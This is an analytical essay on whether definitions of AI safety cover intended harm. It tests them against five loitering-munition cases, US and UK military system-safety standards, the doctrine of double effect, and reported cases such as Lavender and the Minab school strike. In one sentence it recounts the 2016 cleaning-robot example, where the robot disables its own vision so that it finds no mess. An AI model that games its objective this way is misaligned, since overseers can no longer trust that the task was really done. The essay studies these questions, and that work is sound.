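# Whether AI safety covers harm that is intended: autonomous weapons and the definition of safety risk

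## What the boundary is and five cases that test it

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Many of its definitions cover only harm that nobody intended, such as a self-driving car running over a pedestrian or a medical program recommending the wrong dose. But armed forces buy AI systems whose purpose is to kill people. If such a system works as designed and kills the people its commander intended to kill, is that a failure of AI safety?

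Under a definition limited to unintended harm, the killing is not a safety problem, though it may be unlawful or wrong. This follows from a rule, here called the exclusion, that intended harm falls outside the definition of safety risk. Not everyone accepts this rule. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and their examples of harm include state warfare.

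### The terms

Safety engineers had a vocabulary long before anyone applied it to AI. Much of it appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for committees drafting safety standards. Harm here means damage to people's lives, bodies or health (ISO/IEC also count damage to property and the environment). A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a live warhead. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society".

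None of these definitions mentions intention, so a warhead is a hazard whether someone sets it off by mistake or on purpose. Safety does not mean the absence of all risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC also tell drafters to examine both a product's intended use and its foreseeable misuse, which is uncontroversial for a ladder because its intended use hurts nobody.

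An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on the subject similarly describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still qualify if a person decides beforehand what counts as a target. The status of this description is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), called the version in the group's draft report essential and urged governments not to narrow it. Turkey joined the consensus on the text but, according to a UN transcript, treats the description as leaving future understandings open.

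### Two definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to set the field's early technical agenda. It deals with accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of AI systems. In a longer version of the definition, a designer has a task in mind, and the system meant for that task produces "harmful and unexpected results". The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, disable its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess, or try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. In each case the robot does something its designer did not want, which the definition requires for harm to count as an accident.

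Strictly speaking, this defines accidents, not AI safety. But Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussions often call accident risk "AI safety", and their own title can be read the same way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for instance, quote the definition as the paper's account of what distinguishes the field.

The 2016 paper does mention weapons. Near the end, Amodei and colleagues list related problems, including privacy, fairness and "abuse", meaning the misuse of machine learning to attack or harm people. Under abuse, they cite a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons with more than 20,000 signatures. They describe research on all these topics as urgent and promising. They were limiting the scope of one paper, and nothing in it suggests that they considered weapons a minor problem.

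*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might destroy civilisation, still uses "accidental" for unintended harm. It adds that a system can carry out its task effectively and still produce consequences that its designers sought to avoid. An accident therefore does not require a breakdown. A working weapon falls outside the 2016 wording because somebody wanted the result. US military safety standards draw the same line, defining an accident as an event that causes unintended harm.

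Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, starts from safety engineering and defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This definition does not exclude a weapon that works as intended, because using it causes harm, and the only remaining question is whether the risk is acceptable. Habli insists on asking "to whom" it is acceptable, and holds that the people a system affects, or representatives they trust, should help decide.

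Habli returns to intention when explaining the word "harm". Safety engineers also need to know whether anyone intended the harm, who that was, and whether the harm was justified. They treat unintended harm as an accident or incident, and malicious harm as a security event. Surgery fits neither description, since the surgeon means to cut the patient and the expected benefit may justify the cut. An attack on a tank has no obvious place in this scheme. It is intended, the soldiers who launch it would deny that it is malicious, and the people it kills, unlike the surgeon's patient, do not benefit.

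### Five cases

All five cases involve the same weapon, a loitering munition, which is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives on a target. The operator sets the area and a description of the target, normally a tank, and launches the munition. Onboard software picks out the target from camera images. Nobody confirms the choice before the dive, so the munition is an autonomous weapon system.

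1. The munition finds the tank that the operator sent it to destroy, and kills the crew.
2. The software classifies an ambulance as a tank, and the munition destroys the ambulance.
3. The munition hits the tank and also kills bystanders. The commander had predicted their deaths and accepted them.
4. The operator changes the target description and turns the munition on protesters.
5. A state launches thousands of these munitions because they are cheap and put none of its soldiers at risk.

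Nobody wanted to hit the ambulance (case 2), and the strike is clearly an accident under both definitions. Amodei and colleagues describe a likely cause, distributional shift, in which a system receives inputs very different from its training data and makes bad decisions, sometimes without any sign that something is wrong. An ambulance under camouflage netting might be such an input. The munition could still be safe by Habli's definition, because freedom from *unacceptable* risk allows some errors. A munition that hit one ambulance in a million flights might meet that standard.

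The definitions disagree about the tank crew (case 1). The case is easy under the 2016 wording, since intended harm cannot be an accident. It does not fit comfortably under "abuse" either, because a soldier who fires the munition at a tank is using it as its maker intended. The case is hard under Habli's definition. Harm is likely and as severe as it can be, so the answer depends on whether the risk is acceptable. The attacking army accepts the risk to the crew, having bought the weapon for that purpose, but the crew presumably does not. Habli's advice to involve the people affected is hard to follow here, since the people most affected are the enemy. ISO/IEC's appeal to the values of society is no easier to apply when two societies are at war.

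The 2016 wording is hard to apply to the bystanders (case 3), whose deaths are foreseen harm, meaning harm that someone expects and accepts without aiming at it. The deaths are unintended in one ordinary sense, because the attack would have served its purpose even if the street had been empty. But they are not *unexpected*, the word used in the longer version of the definition, so the paper's two versions give different answers. The broken vase is of little help because the robot's designer left the vase out of the instructions, whereas the commander counted the bystanders and went ahead. Under Habli's definition the deaths plainly count as harm, and the dispute is again about acceptance, which the commander gave on behalf of people who had no say.

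Whether the harm to the protesters (case 4) is "unintended" depends on whose intention counts. The designer may never have wanted the munition used against a crowd, but the operator does. For Amodei and colleagues, the list of related problems settles the case, because an operator who attacks protesters is a clear example of abuse. Habli's wording covers the case, and few people outside the government concerned would call the risk acceptable, but Habli's explanation of harm classifies it as a security event.

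The boundary between safety and security is unsettled. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) calls for a clearer one, and points out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by governments, took safety to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". Product safety has a partial answer in what ISO/IEC call "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A company that sold the munition to a government with a record of shooting at crowds would find it hard to argue that case 4 was unforeseeable.

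The mass launch (case 5) looks like case 1 repeated thousands of times, and the 2016 wording classifies each strike just as easily. The total harm is harder to classify. Suppose the state would have stayed at peace, or fought a smaller war, if it had needed to send soldiers. The additional deaths then occur because war has become less of a burden on the attacker, and perhaps neither the designer nor any commander intended that change. Even so, it is hard to identify any unintended behaviour by the munition or any flaw in its design.

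Habli's definition is broader because it counts the social and political setting as part of a system's use and indirect influences as part of causation, so the extra deaths can count as harm from the use of AI. It is harder to say whether the risk is acceptable. The drones make the launching state's soldiers safer, but not the people below. Habli wants decision-makers to consider whether benefits and risks are distributed equitably among everyone affected, which measuring the munition's error rate would not help them judge.

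### What depends on the answer

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's boundary affects which researchers count as experts and who joins political discussions about it. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, add that it also affects funding, which risks get priority, and what kinds of regulation governments pursue. For the munition, a field limited to accidents would mostly need software and test engineers. A field that covered all five cases would also have reason to consult specialists in the law of war and arms control, and perhaps people who live where such weapons fly.

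Testing would also change. An engineer looking for accidents measures how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a tank, and counts killing a tank crew as a success. Someone working from Habli's definition would want the same measurement, but would also expect a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A safety case for a weapon would have to state whose safety it covered.

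The wording of existing definitions shows the effect on reporting most clearly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes incident reporting as recording and sharing cases in which an AI system "has failed or been misused" and harm could have followed. The report covers general-purpose AI, not munitions. An army that adopted its description would report the ambulance case and ought to report the protesters case, but would have no reason to report the tank crew case. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses broader terms. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards", and lets each jurisdiction decide how far those terms extend. The tank crew suffered actual harm, so whether their deaths were recorded would depend on how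 far a government extended the terms.

Some rules apply however AI safety is defined. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits whom armed forces may attack and how, and it governs the munition in wartime. Protesters in a country at peace have to rely on domestic and human rights law. The news outlet ThePrint reported in March 2026 that states agree that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, but that binding international standards specific to them were virtually non-existent. Russia and the United States were among the governments opposing new standards, arguing that existing law is enough. A law on AI safety could add requirements, but only for the cases its definition of safety covers.

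## Why military safety standards count only unintended harm

The exclusion of intended harm is older than AI safety, and engineers who build weapons already work under it. The US military issued its first standard for system safety, the practice of finding and reducing hazards while a system is still being designed, in 1969. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) replaced it. In the foreword to a later edition, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), the department committed itself to protecting people from "accidental death, injury, or occupational illness". Sixteen years later, Amodei and colleagues limited their paper to accidents.

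All branches of the US armed forces have required the safety standard MIL-STD-882 in developing various systems since its release, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on applying a car safety standard to military systems. An engineer working on the loitering munition would probably first encounter the exclusion of intended harm when reading MIL-STD-882.

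### Where the limit sits in the definitions

The current edition of the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), defines a mishap, the US military's word for an accident, as an event or series of events "resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment. It defines a hazard more narrowly than ISO/IEC does, as a condition that could lead to "an unplanned event" of this kind.

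The definition of safety itself is not limited to unintended harm. It is freedom from conditions that can cause death or injury, and a live warhead is such a condition, so by this definition alone no armed weapon is safe. But engineers assess safety by measuring risk, and only mishaps count towards risk. The definition of a mishap includes the word "unintentional", so every risk rating in the analysis excludes intended harm.

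The British standard is similar. Defence Standard 00-056 Part 1 Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), defines an accident as an event that "causes unintended harm" and kills or injures someone. Its definitions of harm, risk and "safe" do not mention intention, but contractors have to look for hazards and the accidents that could follow from them, so their search is limited to unintended harm. A companion volume of guidance from the Ministry repeats the definition of an accident and includes an annex on adopting the American standard.

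Apart from this limit, the category is very broad. The Air Force's public guide *Mishap investigation process* gives an aircraft crash and an ankle sprain at work as examples of mishaps, and says that any such unintended occurrence requires an investigation. The deaths of an enemy tank crew are not mishaps, because they are intended.

### The 2023 change

The Department of Defense amended MIL-STD-882E on 27 September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes. The foreword now mentions reducing the risk of civilian harm alongside preventing accidental death. A new definition of civilian harm covers deaths and injuries of civilians "resulting from military operations". The examples of requirements that a weapons programme should identify at the start now include civilian-harm requirements.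 Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap, so the 2012 wording appears to still apply.

A later revision could still change which harms the standard counts. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, still needed a recommendation and approval. No 882F seems to have appeared since. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the September 2023 version as the most current.

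The new definition of civilian harm applies whether or not the harm was intended. It covers the people in the ambulance, whom nobody meant to hit, and the bystanders whose deaths the commander accepted. It excludes enemy soldiers because they are not civilians.

### The exception for the environment

The second sentence of the mishap definition in MIL-STD-882E adds "negative environmental impacts from planned events". If an army test-fires a missile as planned and the debris leaves toxic metal in the soil, the contamination is a mishap. Read literally, the sentence also applies in combat. If a munition hits a tank and burning fuel runs into a river, the pollution counts as a mishap even though the crew's deaths do not, because they were intended.

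Rodriguez (2012) reports in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing given five months after the standard came out, that the drafters added the sentence so that environmental staff could use the standard's method of risk assessment. Much of what these staff deal with, such as emissions and waste, comes from planned activities, so a method restricted to unplanned events would have been of little use to them.

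The same revision added the word "unplanned" to the definition of a hazard, which Rodriguez says was to emphasise that mishaps are "typically" not planned events. The two additions do not fit together well, because a hazard is now defined as leading to an unplanned event, while some mishaps come from planned ones. Rodriguez describes both definitions as among those critical to reaching consensus, and the mismatch looks like the result of a compromise.

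The exception suggests that leaving out intended harm to people is a choice, not a logical necessity. The standard already requires engineers to rate the severity and probability of harm to rivers and soil from planned events, and its drafters could have required the same for people. The scope of safety work has also widened before. Habli notes that system safety traditionally concerned physical damage, and that psychological and environmental damage were added more recently.

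The exception is a good precedent for counting foreseen harm to people, because soil contamination from a missile is a side effect that planners may foresee, much like the deaths of bystanders. It is a weaker precedent for counting the deaths of the tank crew, which are the purpose of the strike.

### How a hazard gets a rating and a signature

The procedure in MIL-STD-882E has eight steps, and Gill (2012) describes its fundamentals as unchanged from the 2000 edition. The contractor and the programme manager, the government official in charge of acquiring the system, first write down how they will manage hazards and who will accept the risks. They then search for hazards in the hardware, the software, the way people operate the system, and its intended use. The search covers the system's whole life, including transport, maintenance and disposal. They record each hazard in a hazard tracking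 system, which the British standard calls a hazard log.

Next, the team rates the severity of the mishap each hazard could cause. The top category, catastrophic, covers at least one death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A hazard that could kill fifty people therefore gets the same severity rating as one that could kill a single person. The lowest category, negligible, covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000.

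The team also rates probability, on a scale from frequent (A) to improbable (E), with a further level (F) for hazards that it has eliminated. Improbable generally means less than one in a million. A matrix then gives the level of risk for every hazard that remains:

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
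| Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The team then tries to reduce the risk, in a set order of preference. Ideally it chooses a design without the hazard. If it cannot, it alters the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, then adds protective features, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the team should avoid relying on them alone for hazards of catastrophic or critical severity. The team must also verify that the measures work.

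An official must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. In the scheme Rodriguez describes, the top acquisition official of a military service or agency must sign for a High risk, and the executive office above the programme must sign for a Serious risk. The programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A representative of the users must also agree to High and Serious risks. After the system enters service, the team keeps the record up to date, and an official must accept any new or higher risk.

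The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. ISO/IEC base the judgment on the values of society, and Habli wants the people affected to take part in it. The American procedure gives users, but not civilians near a target, a formal say. British contractors work to a test that is stricter on paper. The Ministry of Defence aims to reduce risks to life until they are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

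### What the five cases leave in the log

The procedure exists to prevent events like the one involving the ambulance (case 2). The hazard is that the software may classify another vehicle as a tank, and the severity is catastrophic because a single death is enough for that rating. If the team expects the fleet to make the mistake several times, the probability is occasional and the risk is High. If the team can show that the chance is below one in a million, the risk falls to Medium and the programme manager can accept it.

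The team could remove this hazard by having a person confirm every target, but the munition would then no longer be an autonomous weapon system. The team could also narrow the target description, add a command that aborts the dive, or alert the operator when the software is unsure. Training operators would help, but should not be the only measure. The software would also get a separate assessment, which Gill describes as depending on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. This software would have a great deal of control because it chooses what to hit.

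US Navy guidance on explosives has counted an event as a mishap if human error contributed to a death, even when the ordnance worked as designed. By the same reasoning, if the operator of an autonomous weapon drew its search area around the wrong village by mistake, the resulting deaths could count as a mishap even if the software worked perfectly.

The deaths of the tank crew (case 1) never enter the log. Destroying the tank is the function the army ordered, so there is no unplanned event to analyse. Nobody rates the severity or probability of the deaths, and no official accepts the risk to the crew.

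An engineer could try to rate the intended deaths of tank crews. The severity would be catastrophic and, for an effective munition in regular use, the probability across the fleet would be frequent. The risk would be High, and the first remedy in the order of preference would be to redesign the munition so that it did not kill tank crews. Every improvement in accuracy would make the rating worse. The rating would be useless for designing the weapon, which is a good practical reason to keep case 1 out of an engineer's log. Although the standard was not written for them, the rating might be useful to a parliament deciding whether to buy the munition, or to diplomats deciding whether to ban it.

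The bystanders' deaths (case 3) are as hard to classify here as under the 2016 definition, because the commander expected them but did not seek them. An engineer following the 2012 text could reasonably leave the matter to commanders and their lawyers. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to consider "the undesired impact of normal functions", which fits the bystanders' deaths fairly well. But it calls this especially important for systems integration, so the drafters may have been thinking of one piece of equipment interfering with another.

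Since 2023 the American standard has offered another way to address harm to bystanders. The plan behind the amendment, as Hales quotes it, listed features that weapon designers should consider in safety reviews, including a way to abort after launch and an explosive yield that the user can adjust. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, add that programmes should write civilian-harm requirements into their specifications and pass them on to suppliers. Harm to bystanders can therefore affect a munition's design. But the definition of a mishap apparently did not change, so bystanders' deaths need not receive a rating in the matrix.

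An attack on the protesters (case 4) belongs in the log only if the attacker is unauthorised. British contractors must consider cyber security where "intentional or unintentional unauthorised electronic interactions" could contribute to an accident, and the US directive on autonomous weapons similarly covers interference by unauthorised parties. An attack by a hacker who turned the munition on a crowd would therefore belong in the log, even though the hacker intended the harm. The same attack by an operator on government orders would not fit the clause, because the operator would be authorised. The standards seem to assume that "unintended" means unintended by the armed force that owns the weapon, although neither definition specifies whose intention counts.

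A safety assessment would count only the errors in the mass launch (case 5). Suppose the software mistakes one vehicle in a thousand for a tank. An army that launches fifty munitions will probably never see the mistake, while one that launches five thousand should expect about five wrong strikes. The team rates probability for the whole fleet as well as for the single item, so the larger purchase could raise the risk level. The assessment would not count the additional war, because a state's greater readiness to fight is not a condition of the munition, and the engineers could do little about it short of refusing to build the weapon.

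### Dangerous only to the enemy and only on command

Armies want weapons that are dangerous only to the enemy, and only when someone has given the command. Military safety standards make most sense on this assumption, though they do not state it in those words. The Department of Defense says it aims to field systems that are "safe for Warfighters and for the public", which leaves out enemy forces. The Ministry of Defence starts from an employer's duty of care to its employees, the general public and the wider environment, a duty an army can hardly owe to the soldiers it is trying to kill.

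The American definition of system safety also suggests that safety covers only unintended harm. It requires engineers to make the risk acceptable while keeping the system effective in the field and staying within limits on time and money. A munition's job is to destroy its target, so safety work has to preserve that ability while reducing other dangers, such as a warhead exploding in a truck or a depot fire. Excluding intended harm lets engineers work on preventing such accidents without first agreeing on whether a war is just.

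This division of labour is reasonable if somebody else examines the intended deaths, as commanders and military lawyers are supposed to do under international humanitarian law. But neither safety standard makes a weapon's rating depend on how well they do it, so an unlawful attack that went to plan would not count against the weapon's safety record.

Autonomy also makes "only on command" less precise. With an ordinary rifle, the person who fires also chooses the target. With the loitering munition, the operator gives the command but the software chooses the vehicle, so the equipment that safety engineers analyse now makes part of the decision about whom to kill. Their work covers only the software's wrong choices, which they record as hazards.

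### Intended harm that somebody considers justified

Habli describes a division between accidents and malicious security events. Harm that is intended but considered justified, such as a surgeon's incision, fits neither category. A lawful strike on a tank is another example, at least to the army that launches it.

The comparison with surgery partly supports the military standards. A hospital treats an operation on the wrong leg as an accident, but not a correct incision. Similarly, an army may record a mistaken strike on an ambulance as an accident, but not an intended strike on a tank.

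The justifications differ, however, because the patient normally consents and expects to benefit, while the tank crew does neither. The Ministry of Defence writes that people should face a risk of harm only "where some defined benefit is expected" and the risks are adequately controlled, but it does not specify who should benefit. The justification for the strike depends on the law and the reasons for the war, and a safety engineer has no special expertise in either.

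A British training tool for teams developing military AI covers many kinds of harm, including death, injury, loss of privacy, economic loss and damage to democratic institutions. Its makers, who worked with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, acknowledge that defence sometimes involves intentional harm but state that such harm is not the tool's focus. They also point out that failing to act can do more damage than acting, and remind users that a project still needs a separate ethical risk assessment under the ministry's AI policy.

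## Whose intention decides whether a harm was intended

Neither the American nor the British safety standard specifies whose intention counts. This hardly matters for most equipment, because nobody who makes or uses a forklift, for example, wants it to crush anyone. But at least four parties have intentions about what a weapon does, and they can disagree.

### Four holders of the intention

The designer of the loitering munition intends it to destroy tanks, but has no particular tank in mind and may never learn whether anyone fired it. The state that buys it may want it mainly to deter a neighbour, and so prefer never to launch it. The commander intends a particular attack. The operator intends the launch, but may know little about why the commander ordered it.

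The four agree about the tank crew and the ambulance, but not about the protesters. For two of the four, the answer depends on whether the operator who attacks the protesters is following orders or acting alone. The table shows who intended the deaths in each case.

| Case | Designer | Buying state | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank crew (1) | Yes, in general | Yes, in general | Yes | Yes |
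| Ambulance (2) | No | No | No | No |
| Bystanders (3) | No | No | No, but predicted them | No |
| Protesters (4), on government orders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protesters (4), operator acting alone | No | No | No | Yes |

If the designer's intention decides the matter, the protesters' deaths are unintended in both versions, and if the operator's does, they are intended in both. If the state's intention decides it, the answer depends on whether there was an order. The 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues uses the designer's intention, which is why it needs the separate heading of abuse.

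A simple rule that avoids the choice is to count a harm as intended whenever anyone responsible for the system aims at it. But a death would then fall outside the safety category if a single rogue operator intended it. Suppose the army had left the target description unlocked, and an operator changed it to kill someone. The unlocked description is a design flaw, but the army would not record the death as an accident caused by that flaw.

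### Specified, designed and wanted

People also say that a weapon "worked as intended". They may mean that it met its specification, which is the written list of requirements, or that it followed its design, which is the engineers' way of meeting those requirements. They may also mean that it did what the buyer and the soldiers wanted, which may not be written down anywhere.

Suppose the specification tells the munition to attack tracked armoured vehicles. Some armies use tracked armoured carriers as ambulances. A munition that destroyed one of these ambulances would have met its specification, and its software would have worked as designed, but nobody would have wanted the strike. The software's mistake in case 2 is also unwanted, but it breaks the specification, so acceptance tests written from the specification could catch it. Those tests would not catch the strike on the ambulance.

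The design can also fail to meet the specification. If the engineers trained the software on pictures from a summer exercise, it might work exactly as designed and still miss the required accuracy in snow. An attack on protesters is different because the munition does what its operator wants, regardless of the specification.

The scope of the exclusion therefore depends heavily on its wording. A rule that excludes weapons working as specified would exclude the strike on the armoured ambulance, but a rule that excludes only harm somebody wanted would not.

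### Intending and foreseeing

Philosophers have a long-standing account of the difference between aiming at a harm and merely expecting it, called the doctrine of double effect. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that killing an attacker in self-defence can be permissible because the defender aims at staying alive and the death lies outside that intention. In its usual modern form, the doctrine permits an act with a bad effect under four conditions:

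- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The agent aims only at the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing the explosion will kill civilians next door. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender. A common test is whether the plan would fail if the civilians survived. The factory bomber's plan would still succeed, so the deaths he causes are a side effect, while the terror bomber's plan would fail, so the deaths he causes are a means, which the doctrine forbids.

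Some philosophers reject the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick thought it best, in exact moral discussion, to say that a person intends every consequence they foresee as certain or probable. On that view, both pilots intend the deaths.

Another objection is that a clever description can make almost any harm a side effect. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined cavers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They blow him up with dynamite, then say they wanted only to clear the exit and his death was an unfortunate consequence. Similarly, the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over. Warren Quinn (1989) answered that the doctrine should depend on whether the agent means to involve the victims in something that harms them. The cavers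 do mean to blow the man up, whatever they hope happens to him afterwards. Quinn's version handles the extreme examples well, but it departs somewhat from the ordinary meaning of intending a death.

Judith Jarvis Thomson objected to using intention to decide whether an act is permissible. A pilot who asks whether he may carry out a bombing raid needs to hear about the factory and the hospital beside it, and it would be absurd to reply that everything depends on his own state of mind. Excluding intended harm from safety uses intention to decide a different question, whether a harm is a safety matter, but a version of her objection still applies. An engineer deciding whether to record a danger to people in a street would have to know what the commander intended, even though that does not affect how far the weapon's fragments fly.

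### The predicted bystanders

Under the doctrine, the bystanders' deaths (case 3) are unintended, even though the commander predicted them, because the deaths did not help destroy the tank. A safety standard that defines accidents as unintended harm should, taken literally, count these deaths as accidents, although the word suggests surprise in everyday speech.

A small change in the commander's reasons can change whether the deaths are intended, even if the munition and the number of dead stay the same. If the commander waits until the street is crowded because more deaths will frighten the town, the deaths are a means of frightening it and are therefore intended.

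In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer thought the doctrine too easy on soldiers for this reason, and added a requirement that they also try to reduce the foreseen harm, making sacrifices themselves if necessary. A commander who could have used a smaller warhead but chose the larger one because it was cheaper would fail this requirement. The deaths would still be unintended, so the requirement is more useful for judging the commander than for classifying the harm.

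The law uses different tests. English judges may tell a jury that it can find intention where a defendant knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain, so the bystanders' deaths could count as intended. Under the law of war, the test is whether the civilian harm a commander expects is excessive compared with the military advantage.

### Accepted error rates

Suppose a commander approves a targeting system that misidentifies one person in ten. In any single strike, the commander thinks the target is probably an enemy fighter and would call off the attack if they learned otherwise. Over a hundred strikes, however, the commander should expect about ten wrong deaths. If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong deaths is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The commander can be practically certain that the policy will kill people by mistake, even without knowing who they will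 be.

A wrongly identified man differs from a bystander because somebody aimed at him. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The officer intends to kill *this man* but does not intend to kill *a civilian*. The description that gave the officer a reason to attack seems the better guide to whether the harm was intended. The same holds for a surgeon who means to make every cut but is mistaken about which leg to operate on.

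So each wrong death can be an accident even though the commander knew how often such deaths would occur. This is consistent with safety engineering, where engineers log foreseen failures and have an official sign to accept the remaining risk. The decision to accept the deaths is still deliberate, and somebody is responsible for it.

If foreseen harm counts as intended, and safety excludes intended harm, an army could reduce its recorded safety failures simply by measuring its system's error rate. If it then used the system anyway, the mistaken killings would count as intended and fall outside safety, while the same killings by an untested system would count as accidents. Sidgwick's broad use of "intention" may suit moral judgment, but it is a bad fit for a rule that removes intended harm from safety engineers' work.

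### Lavender

Error rates of this kind are central to a dispute over Israeli targeting in Gaza. In April 2024 the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces much of their investigation, which relied on six Israeli intelligence officers as sources. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes.

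According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. After the check, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence, and one source said that mistakes "were treated statistically." One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

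Some of these mistakes were ordinary errors, such as marking a man who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that once belonged to one. Others may have followed from the definition of "Hamas operative". A source who worked with the data science team said the training data used a loose definition that included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. An officer added that when the army broadened the definition, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence staff. Those markings were correct under the broader definition, so the 10% figure may understate how many of the people marked were civilians.

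The families of the marked men resemble the bystanders in case 3. Two sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. It bombed the men at home because they were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs to save expensive ones. None of this makes the families' deaths a means to an end, so the doctrine counts them as unintended. Saving money on bombs is still hard to reconcile with Walzer's requirement. But one intelligence source thought the policy so permissive that it had "an element of revenge". If that is right, some of the deaths were partly the aim, though an outside observer would have seen much the same strikes either way.

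The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the *Guardian*. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. In a later reply to the *New York Times*, the IDF (2025) denied giving sweeping permission to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It said that treating a Lavender listing as proof would breach its protocols and that it knew of no unit that had done so. It also complained that it could not check the claims of unnamed sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems.

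The two accounts differ more over who accepted the risk than over intention. Neither describes officers trying to kill people they knew were wrongly listed. If the investigation is right, the army as an institution knew the error rate and approved it. If the army is right, any officer who relied on a listing alone was breaking its rules, and the army had not accepted the resulting deaths.

### The school in Minab

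On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform made by Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

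The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months. Public knowledge of the investigation comes from officials who spoke to the press and blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also cites cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

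According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US coverage, the US military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018 satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

On this account the strike was an ordinary accident. The planners hit the building they meant to hit but were wrong about what it was. The missile may have performed perfectly, and former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war had largely done their tasks as programmed. The dispute about Maven is over what its task was. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected the platform to flag outdated information, 凤凰网 reports. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the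 company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If Palantir is right, Maven worked as specified, and the staff expected something outside its task. That could explain why nobody caught the error, but it would not make the children's deaths intended.

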